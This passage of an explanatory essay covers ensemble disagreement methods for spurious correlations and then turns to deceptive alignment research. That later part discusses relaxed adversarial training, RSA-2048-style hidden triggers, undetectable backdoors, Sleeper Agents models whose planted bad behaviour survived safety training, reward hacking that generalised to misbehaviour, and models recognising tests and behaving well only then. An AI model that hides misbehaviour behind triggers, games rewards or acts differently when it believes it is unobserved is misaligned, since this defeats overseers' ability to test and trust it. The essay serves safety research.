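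There is some evidence that training can favour approval over the intended result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. If evaluators reward persuasive wrong answers during training, separating inputs are present but have the wrong labels, which is a different problem from missing inputs. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will give the answers the evaluator would accept instead of honest ones. A disagreement-based ensemble could not fix this by finding more inputs, because the honest hypothesis would no longer fit the labels.

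Developers might have reason to trust a system even when they lack the inputs they would most like to test. Carlsmith writes that he can be confident his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. He adds that an AI system has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive. But trust in a friend draws on long experience of how people who seem decent behave when they do get such chances, and there is no comparable record for AI systems.

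## How often the hypotheses must differ on the unlabeled inputs

Even if a developer has collected some separating inputs, an ensemble may not learn the rules those inputs separate. Each disagreement loss works best at a particular disagreement rate, which is the share of the unlabeled set on which two rules differ. This rate is very low when a large unlabeled set contains only a few separating inputs.

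Benoit and colleagues use the term "spurious ratio" for the share of inputs on which a spurious rule and the true rule agree, so the disagreement rate is one minus that ratio. The "mix rate" of Daniels and colleagues is the disagreement rate itself when there are only two rules. (The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper describes the labeled data, so it is a different quantity.)

### Two losses on the same square

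Benoit and colleagues demonstrate the problem with points in a square. The true rule assigns 1 to points in the right half, and the spurious rule assigns 1 to points in the bottom half. Labeled points come only from the top left quarter, where both rules give 0, and the bottom right, where both give 1. The rules differ in the other two quarters. Every model divides the square with a straight line through its centre, and the first model has already learned the spurious rule.

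Their Proposition 1 describes what the second model then learns. For DivDis, they used a version that trains its hypotheses one after another, as D-BAT does.

| Disagreement rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the true rule | a diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | the reverse of the spurious rule | the true rule |

At a rate of 1, all the unlabeled points lie in the two quarters where the rules differ. D-BAT's second model can disagree with the first on all of them by following the true rule or by reversing the spurious rule, but the reversal would not fit the labels. DivDis trains its models to give independent answers, which means disagreeing on half of the points. The line that does this and still fits the labels is the diagonal that cuts both quarters in two, which would be right on 75% of points spread evenly over the square.

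At a rate of 0.5, the unlabeled points cover the whole square evenly. The true rule differs from the spurious rule on half of them, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT still pushes for disagreement on every point, including those in the labeled quarters. Only the reversed spurious rule disagrees everywhere, and it gets every labeled point wrong.

The proof for D-BAT at 0.5 assumes that models are completely certain of their answers, which makes the penalty for a single agreement infinite. But the usual loss would also be infinite for a single error on a labeled point, so the proof does not really show which term dominates. With less certain models, the outcome depends on $\alpha$, the weight on the disagreement penalty, and Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ has to be large enough. Their experiments with 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points matched the proposition. When they replaced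 the straight lines with small neural networks, D-BAT misclassified training points at rates of 0.75 and 0.5.

DivDis moves away from the true rule gradually. For a disagreement rate $d$ between 0.5 and 1, the angle between its boundary and the horizontal is

$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\left(2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The true boundary is vertical, at 90°. DivDis finds it when the rate is 0.5, but its boundary is at about 56° when the rate is 0.75 and at 45° when the rate is 1.

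### Results on images

Benoit and colleagues then used the pictures that join a digit to a car or a truck, and set the disagreement rate by changing how often each digit appeared with each vehicle in the unlabeled set.

D-BAT did best when the hypotheses differed on all of the unlabeled inputs, and DivDis did best when they differed on half. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Results were similar on pictures of digits paired with coats and dresses.

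As the rate fell from 0.5 towards 0, learning to use the vehicle or garment became harder with every method. Benoit and colleagues expect accuracy to be at chance when no unlabeled inputs separate the hypotheses.

The effect was smaller on CelebA's face photographs, where the label was hair colour and gender predicted it perfectly in the training data.

| Disagreement rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
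|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method was again most accurate at its expected rate, but choosing the wrong one of the two higher rates lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. With no separating inputs, accuracy was 10 to 13 points lower than at the best rate. These accuracies are averages over all test photographs. A rule based on gender could score well above 50% on those photographs if gender and hair colour were still partly related.

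Adjusting the weight $\alpha$ did not solve the problem. On the digit and vehicle pictures, Benoit and colleagues chose the best $\alpha$ separately for each rate and saw much the same pattern. To choose it, they used labeled pictures with random digits, and a developer would not normally have those labels.

### Why rare differences count against the right pair

The mutual-information loss in DivDis shows why a few separating inputs may not be enough. Suppose two rules each answer 1 on half of the unlabeled set and differ on a share $d$ of it. If we know one rule's answer, the only uncertainty about the other's is whether this input is one on which they differ. Their mutual information in bits is therefore

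$$I = 1 - H(d), \qquad H(d) = -d\log_2 d - (1-d)\log_2(1-d)$$

Here $H(d)$ is the binary entropy, which is 1 bit when $d$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 when $d$ is 0 or 1. (One bit equals log 2, or about 0.69, in the natural units that training uses.) The next table compares this quantity with the average D-BAT penalty when both models are 90% confident in every answer.

| Disagreement rate | Mutual information (bits) | D-BAT penalty |
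|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.71 |

If only ten of 1,000 unlabeled pictures of cows and camels show an animal on the "wrong" background, an animal classifier and a background classifier have a disagreement rate of 0.01. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, almost as high as for two identical classifiers.

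Suppose that half of the unlabeled pictures on each background carry a date stamp, and none of the labeled pictures do. A classifier that follows the background but reverses its answer on stamped pictures fits every label. Its mutual information with the ordinary background classifier is zero. DivDis therefore favours this useless pair over the animal and background pair that we want.

If no such feature is available, a head that has learned nothing may have a lower loss. Lee and colleagues gave mutual information a weight of 10 on Waterbirds with a complete correlation. At that weight, 0.92 bits of mutual information would add about 6.4 to the loss, counting the pair of heads once. A head that gave both labels a probability of 0.5 on every image would add only 0.69 to the loss on the labeled data, and its mutual information with the other head would be zero. This did not happen on Waterbirds,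 where the two rules differ on about half of the unlabeled images.

D-BAT has a similar problem. At a disagreement rate of 0.01, its penalty for the right pair is 1.70, barely below the 1.71 for two identical models. A second model that contradicted the first on every unlabeled picture would lower the penalty to 0.20.

A rate of 0.5 suits DivDis only when both answers are equally common. Daniels and colleagues prove that the mutual information of two rules is zero exactly when their disagreement rate is

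$$r^{*} = p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the unlabeled set on which each rule answers 1. If both rules raise an alarm on 1% of inputs, they are independent when they differ on about 2%. DivDis may therefore tolerate a low disagreement rate when the alarms themselves are rare. But the mutual information between two such rules can never exceed 0.08 bits, so the loss also does little to push them apart.

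### More hypotheses and different networks

Adding hypotheses to an ensemble does not guarantee that one of them is the right rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that many hypotheses can all differ greatly from each other without any of them being better than guessing. For example, if four unlabeled inputs all have the true label 0, seven hypotheses could label them 0101, 0011, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1001 and 1111. Every two of these differ on at least half of the inputs, but none is right on more than half. In experiments, increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five brought no meaningful improvement, and DivDis did worse with many more hypotheses.

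The network's tendencies therefore have to favour the right rule. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 70.5% when Benoit and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and 25.0% when they trained the same kind of network from scratch. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 15.0%.

Which network works best can also depend on the unlabeled set. To show this, Benoit and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, into two groups of five kinds. They used two spurious rules. One was easy to learn for an MLP, a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The other was easy for ResNet18, a network designed for images. Both agreed with the true rule on all of the roughly 12,000 training images.

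They built two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images each. In the first, the true rule differed from the MLP's spurious rule on every image and from ResNet18's on half of them. In the second, it differed from the MLP's on half of the images and from ResNet18's on all of them. The table shows D-BAT's test accuracy.

| Disagreement rates with the true rule | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the MLP's rule, 0.5 for ResNet18's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
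| 0.5 for the MLP's rule, 1 for ResNet18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT needs the true rule to differ from the rule its first model learned on every unlabeled input. Since the two networks learn different spurious rules, the same unlabeled set can suit one network and not the other. Accuracy changed steadily as Benoit and colleagues moved from one unlabeled set to the other. They also found a smaller reversal when they compared ResNet18 with a vision transformer, another common kind of image network.

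They compare their procedure to an adversarial attack, because they designed the data knowing both spurious rules. So the experiment shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is. They also tested only D-BAT, although they expect DivDis to behave similarly. The result is still a problem for a developer who wants to collect unlabeled data with the right rate of disagreement, since that rate depends on which wrong rule the network will learn.

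### ACE's minimum rate

ACE pushes the models apart only on the inputs where they already differ most, up to a minimum disagreement rate that the developer sets. For two models, Daniels and colleagues define the loss on the unlabeled set as

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x,\theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x,\theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x,\theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x,\theta_2)\big]$$

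Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the models' parameters, and $\ell(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the negative log of the probability a model assigns to label $y$ on input $x$. The set $T_{01}$ contains the $k$ inputs most likely to get a 0 from the first model and a 1 from the second, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k$ most likely to get the opposite answers. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss on the labeled data.

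With 1,000 unlabeled pictures and a minimum rate of 0.1, $k$ is 50. Training pushes for disagreement on 50 pictures in each direction and leaves the other 900 alone. Suppose the first model gives label 0 a probability of 0.6 on some picture and the second gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, so the combination has a probability of 0.42. If that puts the picture among the top 50, training treats 0 and 1 as the correct labels for the two models. The picture's contribution to the sum falls from 0.87 to 0.02 as both probabilities rise to 0.99. Training can therefore turn small chance differences between the models into confident disagreements.

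Daniels and colleagues raise $k$ gradually from zero during training. When one direction of disagreement is much more common than the other, they use a version that ranks both directions together instead of taking equal numbers from each.

They prove that the right pair of rules gets a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, if and only if the true rate in each direction is at least the assumed minimum. The mutual-information loss and the D-BAT penalty can each reach zero for the right pair only at one specific rate. Training may still not find the right pair, because other pairs can also reach a loss of zero.

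The proof also shows that setting the minimum too high can push the models towards wrong answers. If the two rules differ on only ten of the 1,000 pictures and the minimum is 0.1, training still selects 100 pictures. The rules agree on at least 90 of them, and training pushes one of the models towards a wrong answer on each of those.

### Tests at five disagreement rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets with complete correlations: a toy grid, the two kinds of digit picture, Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI. They set the disagreement rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and gave ACE an assumed minimum rate of either 0.1 or 0.5. The main score was accuracy on both the intended rule and the spurious one, so an ensemble needed one model for each rule to score well.

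With a minimum of 0.1, ACE beat all the other methods at a rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it beat the other methods at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis did its best at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0.

D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest this is because neither rule is clearly simpler in some of their datasets. D-BAT's first model may then learn a mixture of the two rules, and a second model trained to disagree with that mixture is not led to either rule.

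Setting the minimum low to be safe can reduce accuracy too. Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on the standard version of Waterbirds, in which the correlation between bird and background is incomplete. The bird and background rules differ on about half of the unlabeled images. ACE had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with a minimum of 0.5 but only 53.9% with a minimum of 0.1, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. The lower minimum is valid according to the theory, but it leaves unused most of the images on which the two rules differ.

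A minimum that is too high may do less harm than the theory suggests. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with complete correlations, ACE with a minimum of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy across all rates, including 0.1 and 0.25. Raising $k$ gradually seems to be part of the reason, since it substantially improved this version's results at low rates. So ACE may sometimes have learned the intended rule at those rates despite its poor overall scores.

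### Estimating the rate from the loss

A developer usually won't know the disagreement rate. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with many different minimums and comparing the validation loss, measured on inputs held out from training. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, so in theory the loss should stay about the same until the minimum exceeds the true rate. It should then rise, because ACE has to select inputs on which the right rules agree. The best minimum would be the highest one before the loss rises.

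They tried this on four image datasets. The validation loss predicted the rate very well on the two digit datasets and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Choosing the highest minimum within the 20th percentile of a smoothed estimate of the loss worked reasonably well. However, they picked that threshold using the true rates and the test results, which a developer would not have. They call it "somewhat ad-hoc" and say the method needs many trials.

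ACE's validation loss was also useful for choosing other settings, because it tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, how closely the loss tracked accuracy depended on the disagreement rate, so a developer who uses either method at the wrong rate may see no clear sign of the problem in the loss.

### Rates below 0.1

The lowest rate in these experiments was 0.1, which is about the share of fake positives in the measurement-tampering data. The results therefore do not show whether ACE would work if the rules differed on one input in a hundred or fewer.

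A developer could lower ACE's minimum to match. The right pair would again have a loss of zero, but so would many more of the wrong pairs. With a minimum of 0.01, two background classifiers could reach zero loss by giving opposite answers on the blurriest 1% of pictures. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that hypotheses may learn to disagree because of unrelated features, and with a lower minimum, more of those features would produce enough disagreement.

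Batch size is also a practical obstacle. ACE selects its inputs afresh at each training step, from 64 unlabeled inputs in the image and text experiments. With a minimum of 0.01, the version that treats the two directions separately would round $k$ down to zero and do nothing. The other version would round up and select one input per step, but at a true rate of 0.01, about 53% of steps would contain no separating input, and the input selected in those steps would be one on which the right rules agree. Larger batches would help, and Daniels and colleagues describe a way to process a large batch in smaller pieces, but they did not test it at low rates.

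Collecting more inputs from the same source does not raise the disagreement rate. If one input in a million separates the rules, a random sample of 3 million will probably contain a separating input, but the rate in that sample will still be about one in a million. The mutual information of the right pair depends on this rate, not on the number of separating inputs, so a larger sample would not make DivDis favour that pair. ACE might benefit more because it can ignore the inputs on which its models agree, provided that the models already differ slightly on the separating inputs.

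*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives some theoretical reason for caution, although it does not concern disagreement-based ensembles. It considers methods that learn from labeled data collected in several environments and look for features that predict the label in all of them. A quantity $\gamma$ measures how differently the environments affect the spurious correlation. When $\gamma$ is zero, identifying the right features can be impossible even with unlimited data. In one setting where it is possible, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so a $\gamma$ one hundredth as large requires 10,000 times as much data. The disagreement rate is a different measure, and the same formula may not apply to it. The analysis also predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones, which would favour seeking out unusual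 inputs over enlarging a random sample.

If the rules never differ on the unlabeled set, the only valid minimum disagreement rate for ACE is zero, which removes the disagreement loss and leaves an ordinary ensemble.

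## Whether the inputs that matter can be constructed before deployment

If developers have no separating inputs because the relevant condition has not yet arisen, they could try to construct some. For example, someone in 2018 could have written conversations set in a pandemic. Most research on how well this can work concerns adversarial training.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Suppose a developer wants a filter to catch every passage in which somebody gets hurt. Testers write passages that slip past it, the developer adds these to the training data with the right labels, and the testers try again on the retrained filter. A second AI model can do the testers' job. Each passage that slips past the filter is also a separating input, meaning that the filter's rule and the intended rule classify it differently.

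A search that finds no more failures is weak evidence that none remain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagines that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The 25th failure would then take just over a year to find and the 35th more than a thousand years, but a widely used system could encounter both by accident.

The search is easier if it covers only the worst kind of failure. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, follows Christiano in asking only that a model always behave "acceptably". Making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be.

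### The factors of RSA-2048

Some inputs cannot be constructed before deployment, however long the search lasts. Christiano's original example is a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when it sees the solution. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave.

Invented news of a pandemic may work as well as real news, because a model can't verify a pandemic from inside a text conversation. But a model can check a claimed factorization of RSA-2048 by multiplying the two numbers, so a false one would fail. Guessing the real factors is infeasible because there are roughly $10^{305}$ primes of the likely size, though Hubinger thinks someone will likely publish them eventually.

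Hubinger points out that the same problem arises for any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a model might wait for a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a classifier so that it is computationally infeasible for anyone who can only query the altered and original versions to find even one input on which they differ.

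A developer who found the check inside the model could overwrite its result and watch how the model behaves. But the network might compute the check in a form nobody recognises. Trying many changes until one causes bad behaviour is not a fair test, because a harmless model might also behave badly after a large enough change.

### Penalising a model for a described situation

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training as a way around this. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing an actual input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input.

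Hubinger's version of the method relies on an overseer, which in the simplest case is a person who can consult the model $M$ while answering questions. The overseer first describes a class of inputs, $\alpha$, on which $M$ seems especially likely to behave unacceptably. It then estimates how probable it is that an input received in deployment fits the description, and how probable it is that $M$ would behave unacceptably on an input that does. The penalty is the product of the two estimates:

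$$\mathcal{L}_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big) \cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

Here $x \sim \text{deploy}$ means that $x$ is an input drawn from deployment, $\alpha(x)$ means that $x$ fits the description, and $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. $P_M$ is the overseer's estimate of a probability. If the overseer thinks that one input in a thousand will fit the description and that $M$ has an even chance of misbehaving on such an input, the penalty is 0.0005. Training could reduce the penalty to 0.000002 by producing a model that the overseer thinks has a 0.002 probability of misbehaving on such an input.

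In Christiano's version, the overseer answers a single yes-or-no question about whether $M$ is unacceptable on the described class. The descriptions must be limited, because no model could pass if the adversary could write "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger's first factor deals with this, because an overseer who trusts the model will think such inputs very unlikely.

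The product only approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour and can be far too low. If a hundred separate conditions each have a 0.0001 chance of arising and causing misbehaviour, the total risk is about 0.01, but the penalty for any one of them is 0.0001. The adversary would have to describe them all together or find them one after another.

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE could not use a pseudo-input in place of an unlabeled image, because their losses need each model's output on an actual input. Relaxed adversarial training relies instead on the overseer's judgement about what the model would do, so its success depends on how good that judgement is.

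### What the overseer has to be able to do

The overseer has to predict the model's behaviour in a situation that it cannot sample. Hubinger argues that this might be feasible because a condition the model can't notice can't change what the model does, so the overseer needs to consider only the conditions the model responds to. The overseer should be able to identify these conditions, since it can draw on everything the model knows.

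Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, and to give a low estimate only if it can see enough of the model's workings to be sure it would have noticed a problem. Obscurity then doesn't help a deceptive model, but a well-behaved model whose workings are obscure also gets a high penalty. The method therefore needs a model that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is acceptable, and training has to be able to find it with reasonable resources. Hubinger regards this as the most critical requirement and thinks the approach is unlikely to work without suitable tools for looking inside models.

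Another problem is that the overseer gets help from the model it is checking, and if that model is already deceptive, its answers may be too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers already trust, and checking often enough that no version becomes able to fool the overseer between checks. When a check finds a problem, the overseer can search the saved versions by halving the range each time, which takes about ten checks for 1,024 versions, and then restart training from just before the problem appeared.

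Training against the overseer's estimate could also produce a model that only looks acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger agrees that this is a main concern, but he argues that the estimate has to work only until a model would become deceptive. Before then, the model may exploit flaws in the overseer's tools, but only by accident.

Christiano gives a more general reason to expect inspection to help. Doing serious harm on purpose takes skill, and a network acquires skill only in parts that training exercises. Those parts must therefore be active on ordinary training inputs, where an inspector can study them without seeing the trigger. This argument is more convincing for some proxy goals than for others. A system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" would presumably use that goal whenever it wrote code. An exception such as "unless someone has factored RSA-2048" might leave little trace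 until the factors appeared, although some part of the network would have to keep checking for them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, continues to work on the idea. It plans to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, one that stays accurate under attack, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary sampling can't supply the estimate, because if 10,000 test runs contain no catastrophe, the true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. In experiments, ARC's early method for estimating such rates did worse than importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the rare event.

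RSA-2048 is a problem for this plan too. If a developer can describe a distribution of inputs in enough detail to calculate with it, that distribution will give the correct factors a probability of almost zero. The estimated risk will then also be almost zero, and training to reduce it would barely affect the model. Hubinger's penalty avoids this because it depends on what happens given that the factors appear, but nobody has yet built an overseer that can reliably work that out.

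### Models with planted triggers

Researchers can test a safety method on a hidden condition if they put the condition there themselves. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39), Hubinger describes building models with a known failure to test the methods meant to prevent it. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check whether the failure is really gone.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to behave well unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, to see whether it would remove the planted behaviour.

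Training often failed to remove the bad behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. During adversarial training, the researchers found prompts that caused the behaviour without containing the real trigger, and penalised the models for it. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Adversarial training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

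This could happen because "behave well" and "behave well unless the exact trigger is present" both fit the labels on a set of penalised prompts that never includes the trigger. The second rule was also closer to what the models had already learned, so learning it required less change. The two rules would have required different behaviour on the real trigger, but the search did not find it.

These models are old, and their triggers were artificial. The researchers trained the conditional behaviour in directly, so the study shows that it can survive safety training but not that ordinary training would produce it. In The Inside View's interview about the work, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger discusses whether a model that activated flexibly in many contexts would be a closer analogy to deceptive alignment than one with a fixed trigger.

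Later work at Anthropic produced a milder version without planting a trigger. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it had to take actions and not just answer. Nobody had told the model to treat the two settings differently. Safety training that covered only chats was enough to produce the difference.

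In this case, though, the missing inputs were agentic tasks, which developers can easily write at any time. Adding variety to the safety training was one of the remedies that worked. The finding is a reason to build more kinds of input, but it provides little evidence about conditions that developers cannot produce.

### When a model recognises the test

A staged chance to seize power is a useful test only if the system treats it as real. But there is growing evidence that models often recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness.

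In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. They found that models recognised they were being tested more often after this training, and that this recognition made them less likely to act covertly, so part of the good behaviour in such tests may depend on it. Researchers usually measure this awareness by looking for signs of it in a model's written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without writing this down.

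A recognisable test leaves the following two rules tied:

| Situation | Available before deployment | "Never seize control" | "Seize control if the chance is real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | yes | behaves well | behaves well |
| Staged chance that the model recognises | yes | behaves well | behaves well |
| Real chance | no | behaves well | seizes control |

Adding more staged chances does not help if the model recognises every one. The second row cannot distinguish the rules any better than ordinary work does, even though it looks like a test of the third. If the model recognises only some of the tests, the others distinguish the rules. Penalising the model for failing those tests could make it drop the second rule, or it could make it better at spotting tests, as happened with the planted triggers.

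The value of a test that the model cannot recognise is easier to calculate. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in $n$ tests, and before the tests we considered every possible rate of acceptable behaviour equally likely. Hubinger shows that the probability of at least one unacceptable action in the next $m$ uses is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the risk of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. These figures hold only if the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution, with no difference that the model could detect, and a deceptive model would be looking for such differences.

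A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In the comments on a 2026 post about training data, one person says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is very good at identifying tests and rarely sees one where there is none, and another says that Gemini 3 is "downright paranoid" about them. Neither comment is based on measurements. If important decisions always looked like tests to a model, it might behave well when it mattered most, but the post's author would not want to count on that.

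### Broader training scenarios

Seth Herd's post *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) argues that developers should build many more of these situations anyway. Herd, who once worked on neural networks that learned to recognise objects, uses forks as an analogy. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but it may fail on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. Both cases are called "out-of-distribution", but the four-tined fork lies between examples the network has seen, while the wooden fork lies far outside them.

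Herd thinks going from a chatbot's everyday tasks to running the world would be like going to the wooden fork. Developers could make this shift smaller by training on the kinds of decision that worry them. In one of his examples, a user argues persuasively that a model should help copy itself out of its developer's control because leaving it there risks a disaster. In another, a model realises it could influence people to run the world in a way that nearly everyone would prefer. Herd would generate many versions of each decision and vary their length, wording and setting. He expects a small share of such examples could help with little downside.

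Herd cites a precedent from robotics, *CAD2RL* (2016), in which researchers trained a drone's controller in simulated rooms with widely varying walls, lighting and furniture. This greatly improved its flight in real rooms, and the simulated rooms did not have to look exactly like them. But unlike the drone's controller, a deceptively aligned system would have a reason to act differently in a scenario it recognized as staged.

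According to a commenter on Herd's post, Anthropic had already tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this increased its evaluation awareness. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have "pretty much backfired" and called this bad news for alignment in general. He suggested that the examples may have been too few and too alike, and therefore easy to recognise as a group. He thought more varied settings might help, though he was unsure how much. The Anthropic experiment on cheating gives this idea some support, since more diverse safety training helped there, but it does not show that diversity would fool a model looking for signs of a test.

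Another approach changes what a model reads about AI, without staging any decisions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic documents about AI systems. Documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, and documents about aligned AI appeared to reduce it about fivefold. Such documents may shift which rule a model tends to learn when its other training data fits several. This could matter even for conditions that nobody can simulate, but researchers can measure the shift only in situations they can build.

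Herd acknowledges that broader training does not directly address systems that have developed their own internal objectives, and that it could fail if it conflicts with the rest of a model's training. For example, if developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and then teach it to say that it is a helpful assistant, it might conclude, if it reasons well, that the second lesson was false.

It is also unclear what to vary. One commenter doubts that anyone knows which dimensions of a text matter, and points out that covering even slightly more of the space of possible texts could take vastly more data. Twenty features with two possible values each give more than a million combinations, and real conversations differ in far more than twenty ways. Developers would have to judge which features are important, as they do when deciding which inputs to collect.

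For honesty, it is fairly clear which inputs to construct. Herd suggests that a network may represent general honesty separately from honesty when someone can tell, and that training might reward the second. To distinguish the two, a developer needs situations where the developer knows the truth but the model has good reason to think nobody could catch a lie. The developer can build these by hiding the answer somewhere the model does not expect anyone to look, but they stop working once the model learns to expect hidden answers.

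## Whether disagreement noticed during deployment can make up for missing inputs

If developers cannot foresee or construct an input that separates two goals, they could wait for it to arrive during deployment. They would deploy an ensemble that acts while its members agree and stops when they disagree. A person could then decide what to do, and the developers could retrain the ensemble on the new input.

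Disagreement noticed during deployment can make up for missing inputs only if the ensemble's members already give different answers on the new input. The system also has to stop before it acts, unless the damage can be repaired.

The feature $T$ described earlier is 0 in every input that anyone can collect. If one member of an ensemble follows shape and another follows shape unless $T$ is 1, they will disagree on the first input where $T$ is 1, and the system will stop. If both members follow shape unless $T$ is 1, they will make the same mistake, and the system will not stop. The two ensembles have the same disagreement loss before deployment, so training does not favor the one that would stop.

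### Disagreement on unfamiliar images

Models trained to differ on one set of unfamiliar inputs might also differ on others. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that told handwritten 0s from 1s. The D-BAT pairs used the digits 2 to 9, some of them randomly cropped, as their unlabeled set. The test images were blends of a 0 and a 1:

$$x(t) = t\,x_{\text{one}} + (1-t)\,x_{\text{zero}}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2$$

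At $t = 0$ the image is a real 0, and at $t = 1$ it is a real 1. Values of $t$ below 0 or above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two and give images unlike any digit. Uncertainty was measured by the entropy of the two models' averaged prediction. If both models give the label "1" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is about 0.06. If one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value.

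All the pairs classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the decision boundary, where the answer changes from 0 to 1, and were confident about the exaggerated images. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about the exaggerated images. These results are averages over 20 runs, and individual D-BAT runs varied a lot. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that they did not train the models to detect such images, and that the ability is a by-product of diversity, which training can reach in many ways.

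A second test used ensembles of four models trained on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. D-BAT used the other five as its unlabeled set, and the unfamiliar test images came from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. On these images, an ordinary ensemble often gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9, as did MC-Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network. The D-BAT ensemble usually gave its chosen class a probability below 0.7. It was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary ensemble on familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

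It is easier to build an ensemble that raises an alarm than one that contains a correct second hypothesis. A model that reverses its answer on anything unlike the training data is useless as a classifier, but it would still make the ensemble disagree on strange images. Similarly, the Scalable Ensemble Diversification models detected corrupted photographs while classifying almost nothing correctly. But all of these tests used inputs that look unusual, and a real opportunity to seize control might look much like ordinary work.

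### Asking before the mistake

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent would ask for help in time. They put a standard CoinRun agent in levels where the coins had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent trained on such levels chose its next action.

The agent asked when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. Asking this way helped it get the coin more often, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. An anomaly detector on the agent's internal activations did about as well as random asking.

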